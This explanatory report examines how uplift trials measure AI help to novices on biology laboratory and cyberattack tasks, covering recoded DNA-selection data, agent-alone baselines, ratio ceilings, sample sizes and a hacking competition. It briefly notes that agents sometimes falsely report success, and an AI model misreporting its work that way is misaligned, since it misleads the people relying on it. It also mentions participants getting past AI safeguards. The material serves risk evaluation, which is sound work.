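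Hong and colleagues also combined the pass-or-fail results from all five tasks. They chose this analysis afterwards because so few people had completed the core sequence. Their model estimates each participant's general skill and the effect of AI on each task. It also assumes the effects are related, so it pulls each estimate towards the average across tasks. If AI appears to hurt on one task and help on four, the model attributes some of the apparent harm to chance.

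The model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The model gives less weight to the nine people who finished everything and uses the other participants' performance on individual tasks. The estimate's 95% credible interval was 0.69 to 2.35, which means that if the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is in that range.

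The same model predicted a risk ratio of 1.42 for a new task of a similar kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. The upper limit matches that of the primary outcome by coincidence. The researchers compared four models and chose the one that best predicted data it had not seen. The others gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the result doesn't depend much on that choice, though it does assume that the tasks are comparable.

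The figure of 1.42 applies to one task, and gains can multiply over a longer project. If AI raised the chance of success 1.42-fold on each of three independent tasks, it would raise the chance of succeeding at all three about 2.9-fold. The gain for a whole project could therefore exceed 2.62, the upper limit for a typical task.

The planned and later analyses are compatible. Mid-2025 chatbots probably helped novices start and get somewhat further, but any effect on completing the core sequence was too small or uncertain to detect in a trial of 153 people. The planned primary outcome is a more trustworthy test of whether chatbots help novices complete that sequence, because the team chose it before seeing any data. The pooled model gives a better estimate of the effect's size, because it uses far more of the results.

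### A step that nearly everyone seemed to pass

Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while controls became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI users may have lost confidence partly because chatbots frequently recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task, as the chat records show. But the original step scores made this look like a minor problem, because almost everyone in the AI arm who requested materials had requested the right ones.

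For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked in a team from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND that used chat transcripts, study data and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what participants had done. Before starting the laboratory part of the DNA task, participants had to compare sequences on a computer, choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, and pick a method to join them.

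Many participants requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and the original coding counted this as a pass. The reanalysis instead recorded which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

| Participants in the AI arm | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Selected the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | No separate step | 29 |
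| Succeeded at the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after selection | 12/56 = 21% | 12/29 = 41% |

The recoding changes the apparent reasons for failure. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 did not succeed. By the original coding, 44 of them (92%) had selected correctly and failed later, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. After recoding, only 17 (35%) had failed with pieces and a method that could have worked. The other 31 had pieces or a method that would have failed however skilled they were.

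Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41%. The people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory than those who did not. With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

Scoring the last attempt could also exaggerate the selection problem. Participants could try repeatedly, so someone might have chosen the right pieces, ruined the experiment through poor technique, blamed the choice and switched to the wrong ones. The recoding would count that person as failing at selection, although poor technique caused the original failure. Researchers could check for this by scoring the first attempt as well.

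The chatbot was not necessarily at fault for every wrong selection, since a novice could leave out information it needed or ignore a correct answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice and handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models did, so some failures probably came from both the model and the way people used it.

The recoded figures explain failures within the AI arm, but they don't give a new estimate of uplift. To get one, researchers would have to apply the same rule to the controls, who may also have requested the right pieces along with others. Recoding doesn't change the final success rates, which were 15.6% with AI and 18.4% without it.

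### What the recoding teaches about stages

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking of any AI safety evaluation what it measured and what claims that supports. The original selection step measured whether the pieces a participant requested included the right ones, so a participant could have passed by requesting everything. This would be a reasonable check of whether people could obtain the materials, but it's a poor check of whether they knew which ones to use.

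Researchers could avoid the problem by asking participants to commit to one choice before receiving any materials, but this might prompt participants in both arms to think harder about the choice. Scoring what participants use interferes less, but it requires good notebooks and someone to read them. A small pilot could have revealed the flaw if researchers had compared a few passes on the selection step with those participants' notebooks.

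The ordinal model also used only the furthest step each person reached, so correcting a faulty check on an earlier step may not change the score. Someone who used the wrong pieces could still have produced some DNA and submitted it for testing, which counted as a later step. That person's score would stay the same if only the selection step were corrected. For each later step, researchers need to decide whether it should count when the earlier work was wrong.

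The recoding also matters for a wider argument about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain through experience. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, warns against relying too heavily on laboratory inexperience to prevent misuse. The recoding gives this warning some support, since bad selections explain many failures that had looked like poor technique. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable selection still failed, so inexperience at the bench may remain a substantial obstacle.

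### Newer models and agents

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes mid-2025 models made. They expect that future trials with the 2026 models could find greater uplift.

A rough calculation shows how much difference better selection alone might make. If all 60 AI users who requested materials had chosen workable pieces and a workable method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task. That is 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of controls, so the risk ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the people who chose badly were as capable in the laboratory as those who chose well. The calculation also ignores any help that better models might give with the laboratory work.

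The trial can't show what would happen if novices directed agents, because its participants used chatbots. An agent might compare the DNA sequences with specialised software, check its choice and hand the novice a finished list of materials. The selection step would then mainly measure the agent's ability. In the laboratory work that followed, those novices might be less able to notice or fix a problem than people who had worked out the selection themselves, so their success rate might not be 41%.

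Testing this would require a new trial. The old one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and four leading models came out while it was under way. The senior author's post for METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, and notes that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another AI model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. An agent arm could use the same laboratory and tests, but it would need its own participants, and the 2025 completion rates suggest that 75 would be too few.

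## Separating the novice's contribution from the agent's

If an agent completes a cyber task on its own in nine runs out of ten, and 90% of the novices who direct it also succeed, the novices may have added nothing to the success rate. Comparison with a control arm can't detect this, because the control arm only measures how novices do without the agent. The comparison also has to include how often the agent succeeds on its own.

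### Why access may be what matters

A cyberattack does the same harm even if the attacker contributed only the opening instruction, so a government that wants to know how many people could carry one out doesn't need to separate the person's contribution from the agent's. If an agent works for anyone who can install it, then anyone with access to it has the capability, and comparing novices who have the agent with novices who don't measures the added danger. Access can also be cheap, as the computing for RAND's whole re-test cost under $20.

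The person's share matters more for deciding how to respond. If novices do as well as the agent alone, their lack of skill no longer protects anyone, and defenders have to rely on their own security and on limits on who can use the agent. If novices do much worse than the agent alone, their mistakes still offer some protection, but it could disappear without any improvement in the model, for example if people learned to interfere less. If novices do much better, they are supplying something the agent lacks, and researchers should find out what it is, since not all attackers will have it.

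Completing a task in a trial also depends on some things that a real attacker would have to obtain. Researchers usually provide a working account and a computing budget, and they always provide the goal. Safeguards can restrict access too, though they seem to have done little in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This figure is weaker evidence than a count of refusals, because some participants may have met a refusal and not mentioned it.

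### Subtracting the agent-alone run

Let C be the success rate of novices in the control arm, N the rate of novices who direct the agent, and A the rate in agent-alone runs. Then

N − C = (A − C) + (N − A).

The uplift, N − C, is the sum of the agent's lead over unaided novices, A − C, and the novice's contribution, N − A, which can be negative.

For example, 2 of 40 controls complete a task (5%), 28 of 40 novices with the agent complete it (70%), and the agent alone succeeds in 36 of 40 runs (90%). The uplift is 65 percentage points, which is the agent's 85-point lead over the controls minus the 20 points lost when novices direct it.

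In the server task, a novice might hinder the agent. The agent might ask for permission to change the firewall, and a worried novice might refuse. Another might mistake a slow installation for a frozen one and stop it halfway, or give the wrong web address and never notice.

The 20-point loss is a net figure. The novices may have spoiled eight runs that would have succeeded and rescued none, or spoiled ten and rescued two of the four that would have failed. Subtraction can't distinguish these cases, but researchers can learn more by copying the agent's session when a novice intervenes. They save the state of the agent and its target, then let several copies continue with the intervention and several without it. If eight of ten copies succeed without the intervention and three of ten with it, that intervention lowered the chance of success by about 50 points. Researchers can't restore a person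 to an earlier state, so this works only for the part of the attempt that the agent could have carried on alone.

Extra agent-alone runs are cheap, but they make the estimate only slightly more precise. With 40 novices and 40 runs, the 95% interval for the 20-point loss is about 3 to 37 points. With 400 runs and the same 40 novices, it would still be about 5 to 35, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of novices.

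Comparing novices who use the agent with the agent alone is fair only if the agent has the same model, tools, computing budget and number of attempts in both conditions. Suppose the agent succeeds in half of its runs, and each novice has time for two. If the runs are independent, 75% of novices will succeed at least once, 25 points above the rate for a single agent-alone run. A short program could have produced the same gain by restarting the agent when a checker rejected its first answer. Without a checker, the novice would have to notice the failure, so restarting the agent would be a real contribution.

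A security expert who writes the agent's instructions for the agent-alone runs may include knowledge that no novice has. Researchers can avoid this by giving the agent the same task sheet as the participants. They could also run the agent on each novice's opening prompt with no further help. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time from the task sheet and 60% from the novices' prompts, and novices who stay to supervise succeed 70% of the time, then the novices' wording lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and their supervision raised it by 10.

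For laboratory work, the agent-alone rate is zero unless the agent controls robots, so the novice gets credit for everything. The comparison is still possible for stages done on a computer. In Hong and colleagues' DNA task, for instance, researchers could compare the materials an agent chose alone with those novices chose with its help.

### Novices and models on biology questions

Scale AI and SecureBio compared assisted novices with models working alone, although the participants used chatbots rather than agents. Ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology answered questions from six tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The 47 participants who could program mostly did one longer task each and worked either with or without AI throughout. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.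 Those working with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those working without it could search the web with AI search features turned off.

AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.5 times as high. The paper's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. The gain varied by test. On one virology test, the average score rose more than fivefold, from 0.051 to 0.277.

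Assisted novices also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts averaged 0.222 on the virology test, and 0.310 against the novices' 0.413 on a test about human pathogens. They scored higher than the novices in molecular biology, with 0.325 against 0.253. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, at most a third of the novices' time, so some of the novices' lead may come from working longer. No expert had AI, so the study also can't show whether experts would have gained more from the same models than novices did.

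The models alone often did better still.

| Test | Novices with AI | Model alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 | −0.239 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 | −0.183 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 | +0.002 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 | +0.171 |

On the pathogen test, controls scored 0.104. The uplift of 0.309 therefore consists of the models' lead of 0.307 over controls and a human contribution of 0.002. Without the model-alone scores, the trial would have shown that novices with AI outperformed experts, but not that the novices added almost nothing to the average model's score.

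The researchers conclude that participants failed to get the best out of the models. Scale AI adds that risk depends on both the model and how people use it. This is probably right, but comparing novices with the best model exaggerates their failings, because they could not know in advance which model would be best. The paper offers the molecular biology and LAB-Bench scores as examples of the best model's lead. The average is a fairer baseline for someone choosing among several models. The pathogen and Humanity's Last Exam rows use averages, and neither shows a loss.

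Why would a person with a good model do worse than the model? Suppose the model alone is right with probability m. The novice replaces a share s of its right answers with wrong ones and corrects a share f of its wrong answers. The novice's contribution is

(1 − m)f − ms.

If s and f are both 10%, the novice adds 8 percentage points when the model is right 10% of the time, makes no difference when it is right 50% of the time, and subtracts 8 points when it is right 90% of the time. The novice is equally competent in all three cases, but a better model leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. Researchers running trials with stronger models should therefore expect the person's contribution to fall and eventually turn negative, unless people also become less willing to overrule the model.

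The study's results loosely fit this pattern. Novices added most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models were weakest. Participants who deferred more to the models also tended to score higher, although 83.1% of those with AI tried to verify the models' output.

Spoiled answers can't easily explain the whole gap in molecular biology, though. Even if the novices had corrected none of the model's wrong answers, they would have had to discard almost half of its right ones to fall from 0.492 to 0.253. More likely, many of them never saw those right answers, because they asked a weaker model or asked about only part of the question.

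The apparent gain on Humanity's Last Exam is also uncertain. The study used only 18 of its questions, so the novices' score of 0.278 would correspond to five right answers. The best model alone scored 0.211, or about one question fewer. A few participants also found questions from this test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped using it early. The models had no chance to revise their answers, while participants had up to four hours and could search the web, so some of the human contribution may have come from the extra time and tools.

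### Expertise and agents at work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has much more data on people who direct agents, but it is not an experiment. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

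The model also judged whether each session succeeded. "Verified success" required at least one piece of firm evidence, such as a passed test, saved work that matched the request or explicit confirmation from the user.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |

If the agent's ability alone determined the result, the two columns should match. Differences in the tasks users chose don't seem to explain the gap, because Anthropic compared sessions from the same month, with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, by users in the same broad occupational group.

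The way Anthropic measured expertise may explain some of the gap in verified success between novices and experts. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice. Another was what the user asked Claude to check. People who ask for tests leave more evidence of success, and a novice's program that works just as well would not count as a verified success if the novice never tested it. The gap in partial success, which depends less on such evidence, is smaller in relative terms.

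Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did 29% of the time. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate, which suggests that a modest amount of knowledge is enough. A novice might learn that much during a long trial, or from a chatbot the evening before.

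These data probably overstate how much expertise would matter in a cyber trial with a flag. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. In a flag-based trial, the researchers have already made the most important planning decisions, so the novice has fewer chances to make bad ones. Anthropic also excluded sessions in which a user ran a single prompt without a conversation, which would have been closest to an agent-alone run. We can therefore see that experts did better than novices, but not whether novices did better or worse than Claude would have alone.

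Hacking competitions used for training and education provide smaller pieces of evidence. Schachner and Wachter's student clearly contributed when she did a calculation by hand that her agent couldn't do. The weaker results of less-skilled Hack The Box teams with agents are consistent with a negative contribution from the teams, but self-selection could also explain them. Running the same agents alone on the same challenges would show how much each team had improved or worsened the agents' results.

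### Interventions and stalled runs

Researchers can use an agent's log to count how often a person stepped in after the opening instruction. In Anthropic's data, a typical prompt from a novice led to about five agent actions, compared with 12 for an expert. At those rates, a 60-action job would take 12 prompts from a novice and five from an expert. Experts may get more from each prompt because they specify the work more precisely.

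The number of interventions alone is a weak measure of the novice's contribution, because typing "continue" counts the same as finding a fault the agent missed. Researchers should separate approvals and restarts, which a simple program could handle, from technical corrections and changes of goal. They should also record when a novice supplies something the agent could not get, such as a password or an instrument reading.

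A low number of interventions can mean that the agent needed no help or that the novice didn't notice that it did. Comparing successful and failed attempts helps to tell these apart. If novices intervened about twice in both, but the agents in the failed attempts had been attacking the wrong machine for hours, the novices in those attempts missed their chance to help.

A person's skill should matter most when a run stalls. Anthropic looked at sessions with evidence of trouble, such as errors, failed tests or repeated attempts at the same thing. Only 4% of novices' troubled sessions ended in verified success, compared with 15% of experts'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without any code written, and more experienced users abandoned 5% to 7%. Even so, 60% of novices' troubled sessions ended in at least partial success.

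The estimated value of the work in a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. Anthropic suggests that novices get stuck on routine problems while experts get stuck on hard ones. A trial can avoid this difference by giving every participant the same stall, such as a process that always hangs at a certain point. Researchers can then record how many participants notice it, how long they take and how many get the agent moving again. Without a planned stall, a very reliable agent may stall too rarely to study.

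### Active time and cost

Active human time is the time a person spends instructing the agent, reading its output and checking its work. Suppose a task takes a developer four hours without AI. With an agent, the developer spends one hour on the task and answers email during the three hours the agent works. The agent appears to save no time if the developer records all four hours, but appears to make the work four times as fast if the developer records only the active hour.

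This happened in the study that Becker and colleagues ran for METR (2026). It involved 57 experienced developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers worked on something unrelated while they waited for an agent. The quality of the finished work also differed between conditions in some cases, so tasks that took the same time did not always produce equally good work.

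Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks hides the largest gains. Among developers who had also taken part in METR's earlier study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the results only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

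The November pilot, which compared users of two Claude models, avoided both problems. Everybody worked on the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. The eight-hour limit applied only to active time, so participants gained nothing from how they counted the hours spent waiting. METR also expressed the gain as human effort saved, which is easier to interpret than a percentage improvement in a script's speed.

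Neither study used novices. Participants in the February study had a median of ten years' experience, and METR designed the November pilot to measure uplift for researchers. Active time may mean something different for a novice, who could spend hours reading output without understanding it. A trial of novices could still measure active time but should also record what people did during it. It should record how much computing the agents used as well, because one person might spend an hour of active time and run an agent for an hour, while another spends the same active time and runs one for 20.

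Measuring cost in dollars puts human time and computing on the same scale. Suppose an agent working alone costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, so each success costs $50 on average. If a novice supervises for two hours at $15 an hour, an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 70% of the time, so each success costs about $71. The novice adds 30 percentage points to the success rate, which would make supervision the better choice for an attacker with only one chance, but an attacker with unlimited attempts would spend less per success by running the agent alone.

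METR has made a similar comparison for AI research, as The Decoder reports. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours to make an already highly optimised program 1% faster, which would cost about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then worked on the problem alone, with up to $10,000 for each run. METR calculated how much each model could spend before further progress cost more than human work. This limit ranged from $0 to $3,300, so people were cheaper from the start than at least one model. METR stressed that its estimate of the human cost was very uncertain. The same method could show when a novice's time becomes worth paying for, but a novice might make no progress on such a task, in which case paying the novice would never be better value than spending more on the agent.

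### Recognising success

Agents sometimes report success when they have failed, so a novice's ability to judge the result can be an important part of their contribution. Suppose 20 agents all report success, and 12 of them are right. The novices accept all 12 real successes and six of the eight false ones. They have judged 14 of the 20 cases correctly, or 70%, but believing every report would have scored 60%. It is clearer to give separate rates for real and false successes, which show that the novices recognised every real success but caught only a quarter of the false ones.

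The Scale AI and SecureBio study suggests that novices will find it difficult to judge when their work is correct. Participants regularly recorded their best answer and their confidence in it. When participants with AI reported 100% confidence, their accuracy averaged about 45%, compared with about 35% for equally confident controls. Confidence was a somewhat better guide with AI, but still a poor reason to stop working. However, the study used biology questions, whereas a novice with an agent may be able to open a web page or run a program to see whether it works.

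In Anthropic's analysis, user confirmation is also one of the signs that can make a session count as a verified success. If novices are easier to satisfy, some of their 15% may be false successes, and the true gap between novices and experts would be wider. If novices confirm success less often, some of their real successes may be missed, and the true gap would be narrower.

Researchers can test participants' judgment by showing everyone the same set of finished runs, some successful and some not, and asking which ones worked. Unlike in the main task, each person makes several judgments, and no one gets an easier test because their agent performed better. The runs should include the agent's confident summaries, since a novice would normally see those. Some participants should also be free to inspect the target themselves, because a novice who can't judge a report by reading it may still think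 to check.

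## How the choice of measure changes the uplift estimate

Even with an exact record of how far every participant got, researchers could report very different uplifts depending on the measure they chose. A simple model shows how this happens, and why the estimates differ more for an agent than for a chatbot.

### A chain of five stages

All the numbers in this model are invented. A task has five stages, and participants must pass each one before they can try the next. Everyone in the same arm has the same probability, p, of passing any stage they reach. To finish, a participant has to pass all five, so the probability of completion is p⁵. The probability of passing at least one stage is p, the probability of passing at least two is p², and so on. The sum of these probabilities is the average number of stages passed:

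p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵.

A plan score can fit into the same model. Suppose experts mark the five steps of a written plan separately, and each step is correct with probability p. They can give credit for step 4 even if step 1 is wrong, so the average share of correct steps is p. Real participants can often describe a step they couldn't carry out, so their plans would probably score higher than p, but using the same p for every measure makes the measures easy to compare.

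| Measure | Control (p = 0.5) | Chatbot (p = 0.7) | Agent (p = 0.95) | Chatbot ÷ control | Agent ÷ control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan steps correct, or pass rate per stage | 50% | 70% | 95% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Average stages passed | 0.97 | 1.94 | 4.30 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Completion | 3.1% | 16.8% | 77.4% | 5.4 | About 25 |

The largest estimate is about four times the smallest for the chatbot and about 13 times the smallest for the agent. Completion differs so much from the other measures because the advantage at each stage multiplies. Over five stages, a 1.4-fold advantage per stage becomes 5.4-fold, and a 1.9-fold advantage becomes about 25-fold.

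The agent's estimated advantage over the chatbot also depends on the measure. The agent's users get 1.4 times as many plan steps right, pass 2.2 times as many stages and finish 4.6 times as often. A developer that had tested both systems only with written plans might think the agent was a modest improvement.

Longer tasks increase the risk ratio further but can make it harder to observe. With ten stages instead of five, chatbot users would be about 29 times as likely to finish as controls, but only 2.8% of them would finish, against 0.1% of controls. A trial with 75 people in each arm would probably have about two finishers with the chatbot and none without it. Going from five stages to ten lowers the risk difference from 13.7 percentage points to 2.7 but raises the risk ratio from 5.4 to 29, so reporting only one of them can make the longer task look far more or far less worrying.

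### A stage the agent can't help with

The model assumes the agent helps equally at every stage, which is roughly plausible for a task done entirely on a computer. Laboratory work usually includes something the agent can't do. Suppose one of the five stages depends on manual skill, and people in both arms pass it half the time. The agent still raises the pass rate on each of the other four to 95%. The completion rate with the agent is then 41%, about 13 times the control rate instead of 25 times.

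That result is the same wherever the manual stage is in the chain, because the order of the factors doesn't change their product. But the average number of stages passed depends on the order. Agent users pass an average of 2.3 stages if the manual stage comes first, since half of them fail before the agent can help, and 3.9 if it comes last.

The contrast between the two measures is sharper if nobody in either arm can pass the manual stage. Completion is then zero in both arms and shows no uplift, but the stage score can still show a large uplift.

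| Position of the impossible stage | Average stages, control | Average stages, agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Third | 0.75 | 1.85 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 0.94 | 3.52 | 3.8 |

In all three cases the agent is equally capable and nobody can complete the task. If the researchers want to know how many people could carry out the task today, zero is the right answer. But the agent could still make a difference, because somebody may find a way round the impossible stage. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on two trials of novices in biology, describes the possibility that a novice designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. If hired staff always succeeded at the impossible stage, completion in the model would be 6% for controls and 81% for agent users. The uplift would rise from nothing to 13-fold, although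 neither the agent nor the novices had improved.

Trials also leave out stages that a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues, for example, excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Suppose a real project adds one such stage to the original five, and one novice in ten can complete it, with or without AI. Completion then falls to a tenth in both arms. The risk ratio is still about 25, but the risk difference falls from 74 percentage points to about 7. Anyone using a trial's risk difference to estimate the number of additional attackers therefore has to allow for the stages the trial left out.

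### Strong and weak participants

In the model, everyone in an arm is equally able, so a participant who passes one stage is no more likely than the others to pass the next. Real people differ in ability, and this has a surprisingly large effect on completion.

Suppose half of the controls are strong and pass each stage 80% of the time, and the other half are weak and pass each stage 20% of the time. As before, 50% of controls pass the first stage. But 33% of the strong controls and almost none of the weak ones finish every stage, so overall completion is 16.4% instead of 3.1%. If the agent raises everyone's pass rate to 95% at each stage, the risk ratio for completion is 4.7 instead of 25.

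Among the controls, 50% pass the first stage, 68% of those who reach the second stage pass it, and 80% of those who reach the fifth stage pass it. The stages are equally hard, and the rates rise only because weak participants have dropped out. Researchers could easily but wrongly conclude from the rising rates that the later stages are easier.

Differences in ability also affect trials that start different participants at different stages, which is otherwise a good way to study bottlenecks. Researchers might estimate the completion rate by multiplying the pass rates of the separate groups. In this example, each group of controls would pass its stage 50% of the time, so the estimate would be 3.1%, about a fifth of the true rate. The estimate for the agent arm would be correct because everyone there has the same ability. The researchers would therefore report a 25-fold uplift when the real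 one was 4.7-fold. Having some participants attempt the whole task would reveal the error.

The trial by Hong and colleagues provides some direct evidence that ability mattered. Controls with higher nonverbal reasoning scores had higher odds of success at growing cells (odds ratio 1.95, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.44). The association in the AI arm was similar, at 1.84, though its interval just included no effect. The researchers found no sign that the effect of AI depended on reasoning score or prior experience with biology or AI, but they could examine this only for cell growing because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

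Repeated attempts can also depend on one another. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes "answer shopping", in which some novices kept delegating challenges to an agent in the hope of an easy success. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices overall. One likely reason is that novices shop for answers mainly on challenges that are hard for the agent. If so, five more attempts at a challenge the agent has already failed are less likely to succeed than its average success rate suggests.

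### How high a ratio can go

When uplift is measured as a ratio of average scores, it can't exceed the maximum score divided by the control group's average. In the virology protocol trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.498 out of 1 for people with the model and an uplift of 1.82, so the control group averaged about 0.27. If everyone with the model had written a perfect protocol, the uplift would have been 1 ÷ 0.27, or about 3.7.

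The maximum possible uplift was lower still, at 2.9, in the trial of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants using the model averaged 0.668, with an uplift of 1.97, which implies a control average of 0.34. Anthropic attributes the controls' higher score in this trial to the extra time, as both groups had four days instead of the two allowed in the earlier trial.

Anthropic had registered in advance that an uplift above 2 would be an important sign of growing capability. With controls at 0.27, AI users needed to average about 0.55 to pass that threshold, but with controls at 0.34 they needed 0.68. If an even longer trial had let controls reach 0.5, no model could have passed. The trial measured an uplift of 1.97, but with only 10 people using the model and 11 controls, it was too small to show whether the true uplift was above 2. Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.6 gives the Opus 4.5 users' average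 as 0.61, which would lower the uplift to about 1.8 if the control score stayed the same.

Large improvements near the top of the scale hardly change the ratio. With controls at 0.27, an average of 0.9 gives a ratio of 3.3 and a perfect score gives 3.7. Yet the last tenth of the marks might cover every error that would still ruin the experiment. Plan scores therefore compress large effects, so they become less useful as AI systems improve.

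Uplift looks larger when measured by errors than by correct steps. In the five-stage model, a control's plan contains 2.5 errors on average and an agent user's contains 0.25. The share of correct steps is 1.9 times as high with the agent, while the number of errors falls tenfold. The error ratio can become enormous when very few errors remain. Reporting both arms' averages lets readers calculate either ratio.

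Success rates have the same limit. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 55.3% of controls succeeded at growing cells, so the risk ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8. The researchers suggest that their pooled analysis probably rules out effects larger than 2.62-fold for a typical task, but the control success rate had already made effects that large impossible for growing cells. Only 6.6% of controls completed the core sequence, which left room for a risk ratio of up to 15.

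An odds ratio has no such maximum, but it can far exceed the risk ratio when success is common. For the agent in the model, the risk ratio for completion is about 25 and the odds ratio is 106.

### How many participants each measure needs

Completion magnifies uplift, but it also discards most of the information about each participant. A trial that uses it may therefore need more people to detect the same AI system. A standard approximation for the number needed in each arm is

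n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)².

Here p₀ and p₁ are the completion rates without and with AI. The factor 7.84 gives 80% power with the usual 5% limit on false positives. For the invented chatbot, the rates are 3.1% and 16.8%, and the formula gives about 71 people per arm. Fisher's exact test, which is safer when successes are rare, would need closer to 90 per arm.

For average scores, the variance in each arm replaces the terms in square brackets, and the difference between the averages replaces p₁ − p₀. Comparing stages passed would then take about 41 people per arm, and comparing the share of correct plan steps would take only about 18. The plan score needs the fewest people because each participant provides five separate marks, even if their first step is wrong.

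These savings shrink when participants differ in ability, because a weak participant tends to get all five steps wrong. In the example with strong and weak controls, the variance of the control group's plan scores is more than double what it would be if the controls were equally able. The trial would need more people, and having experts grade finer steps would not help much.

The agent's effect on completion is so large that almost any trial would detect it. The formula gives three people per arm, but this is too few for its approximation to work. Fisher's exact test counts the ways the successes could be split between the arms. If all three agent users finish and no controls do, chance alone would put all three successes in the agent arm one time in 20. Counting an equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to 10%, so even a perfect result would not be statistically significant.

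The exact test has about 87% power with eight people per arm and about 74% with seven. Sixteen participants would usually be enough to show that this agent helps, while a trial of the chatbot would need at least 140. But the estimate from such a small trial would be very imprecise. If six of eight agent users finished, the 95% interval for their completion rate would run from 35% to 97%, so the researchers would know that the agent worked for many novices, but not whether it worked for a third of them or nearly all.

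If novices directed an agent nearly as well as Sperisen and colleagues did in RAND's re-test, the effect would be about this large, and a small trial could confirm it. A small trial would poorly measure how much novices help or hinder the agent, because that difference is usually much smaller.

### The NeuroGrid competition

Different measures gave opposite results in NeuroGrid, Hack The Box's November 2025 competition. It had 36 challenges, and the company's analysis covers the 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. People oversaw the agents, and teams chose whether to use one.

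*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing from the vendor Hack The Box, compares the groups at several levels of the ranking. The solve rate is the share of challenges that teams solved.

| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI ÷ human-only | Speed advantage of AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | Not given separately |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 312% |

In one competition, AI's advantage shrank towards the top of the ranking when measured by solve rate but grew when measured by speed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the solve-rate advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, while SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), covering the same competition, emphasised speed and output.

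Part of the disagreement arises because no team can solve more than all the challenges, which limits the ratio between teams' scores. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, more than the best AI team's 32, so AI could not have raised that team's score. If the top human-only teams solved half of the challenges, the ratio at that level could not exceed 2. Speed has no comparable limit, so it can still differ greatly between teams that solve most of the challenges.

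The speed figures cover only teams that solved a given challenge, so slow teams that succeeded only because of AI would make AI look less helpful, as in RAND's cyber trial. The reported speeds also conflict. Hack The Box says that among all teams that solved a challenge, those using AI were 43% faster, based on median times for each challenge, but Help Net Security says they were marginally slower on average. A few very slow solves could explain this by raising the AI teams' average time without much affecting their median, but neither source gives enough data to check. SecurityBrief US reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

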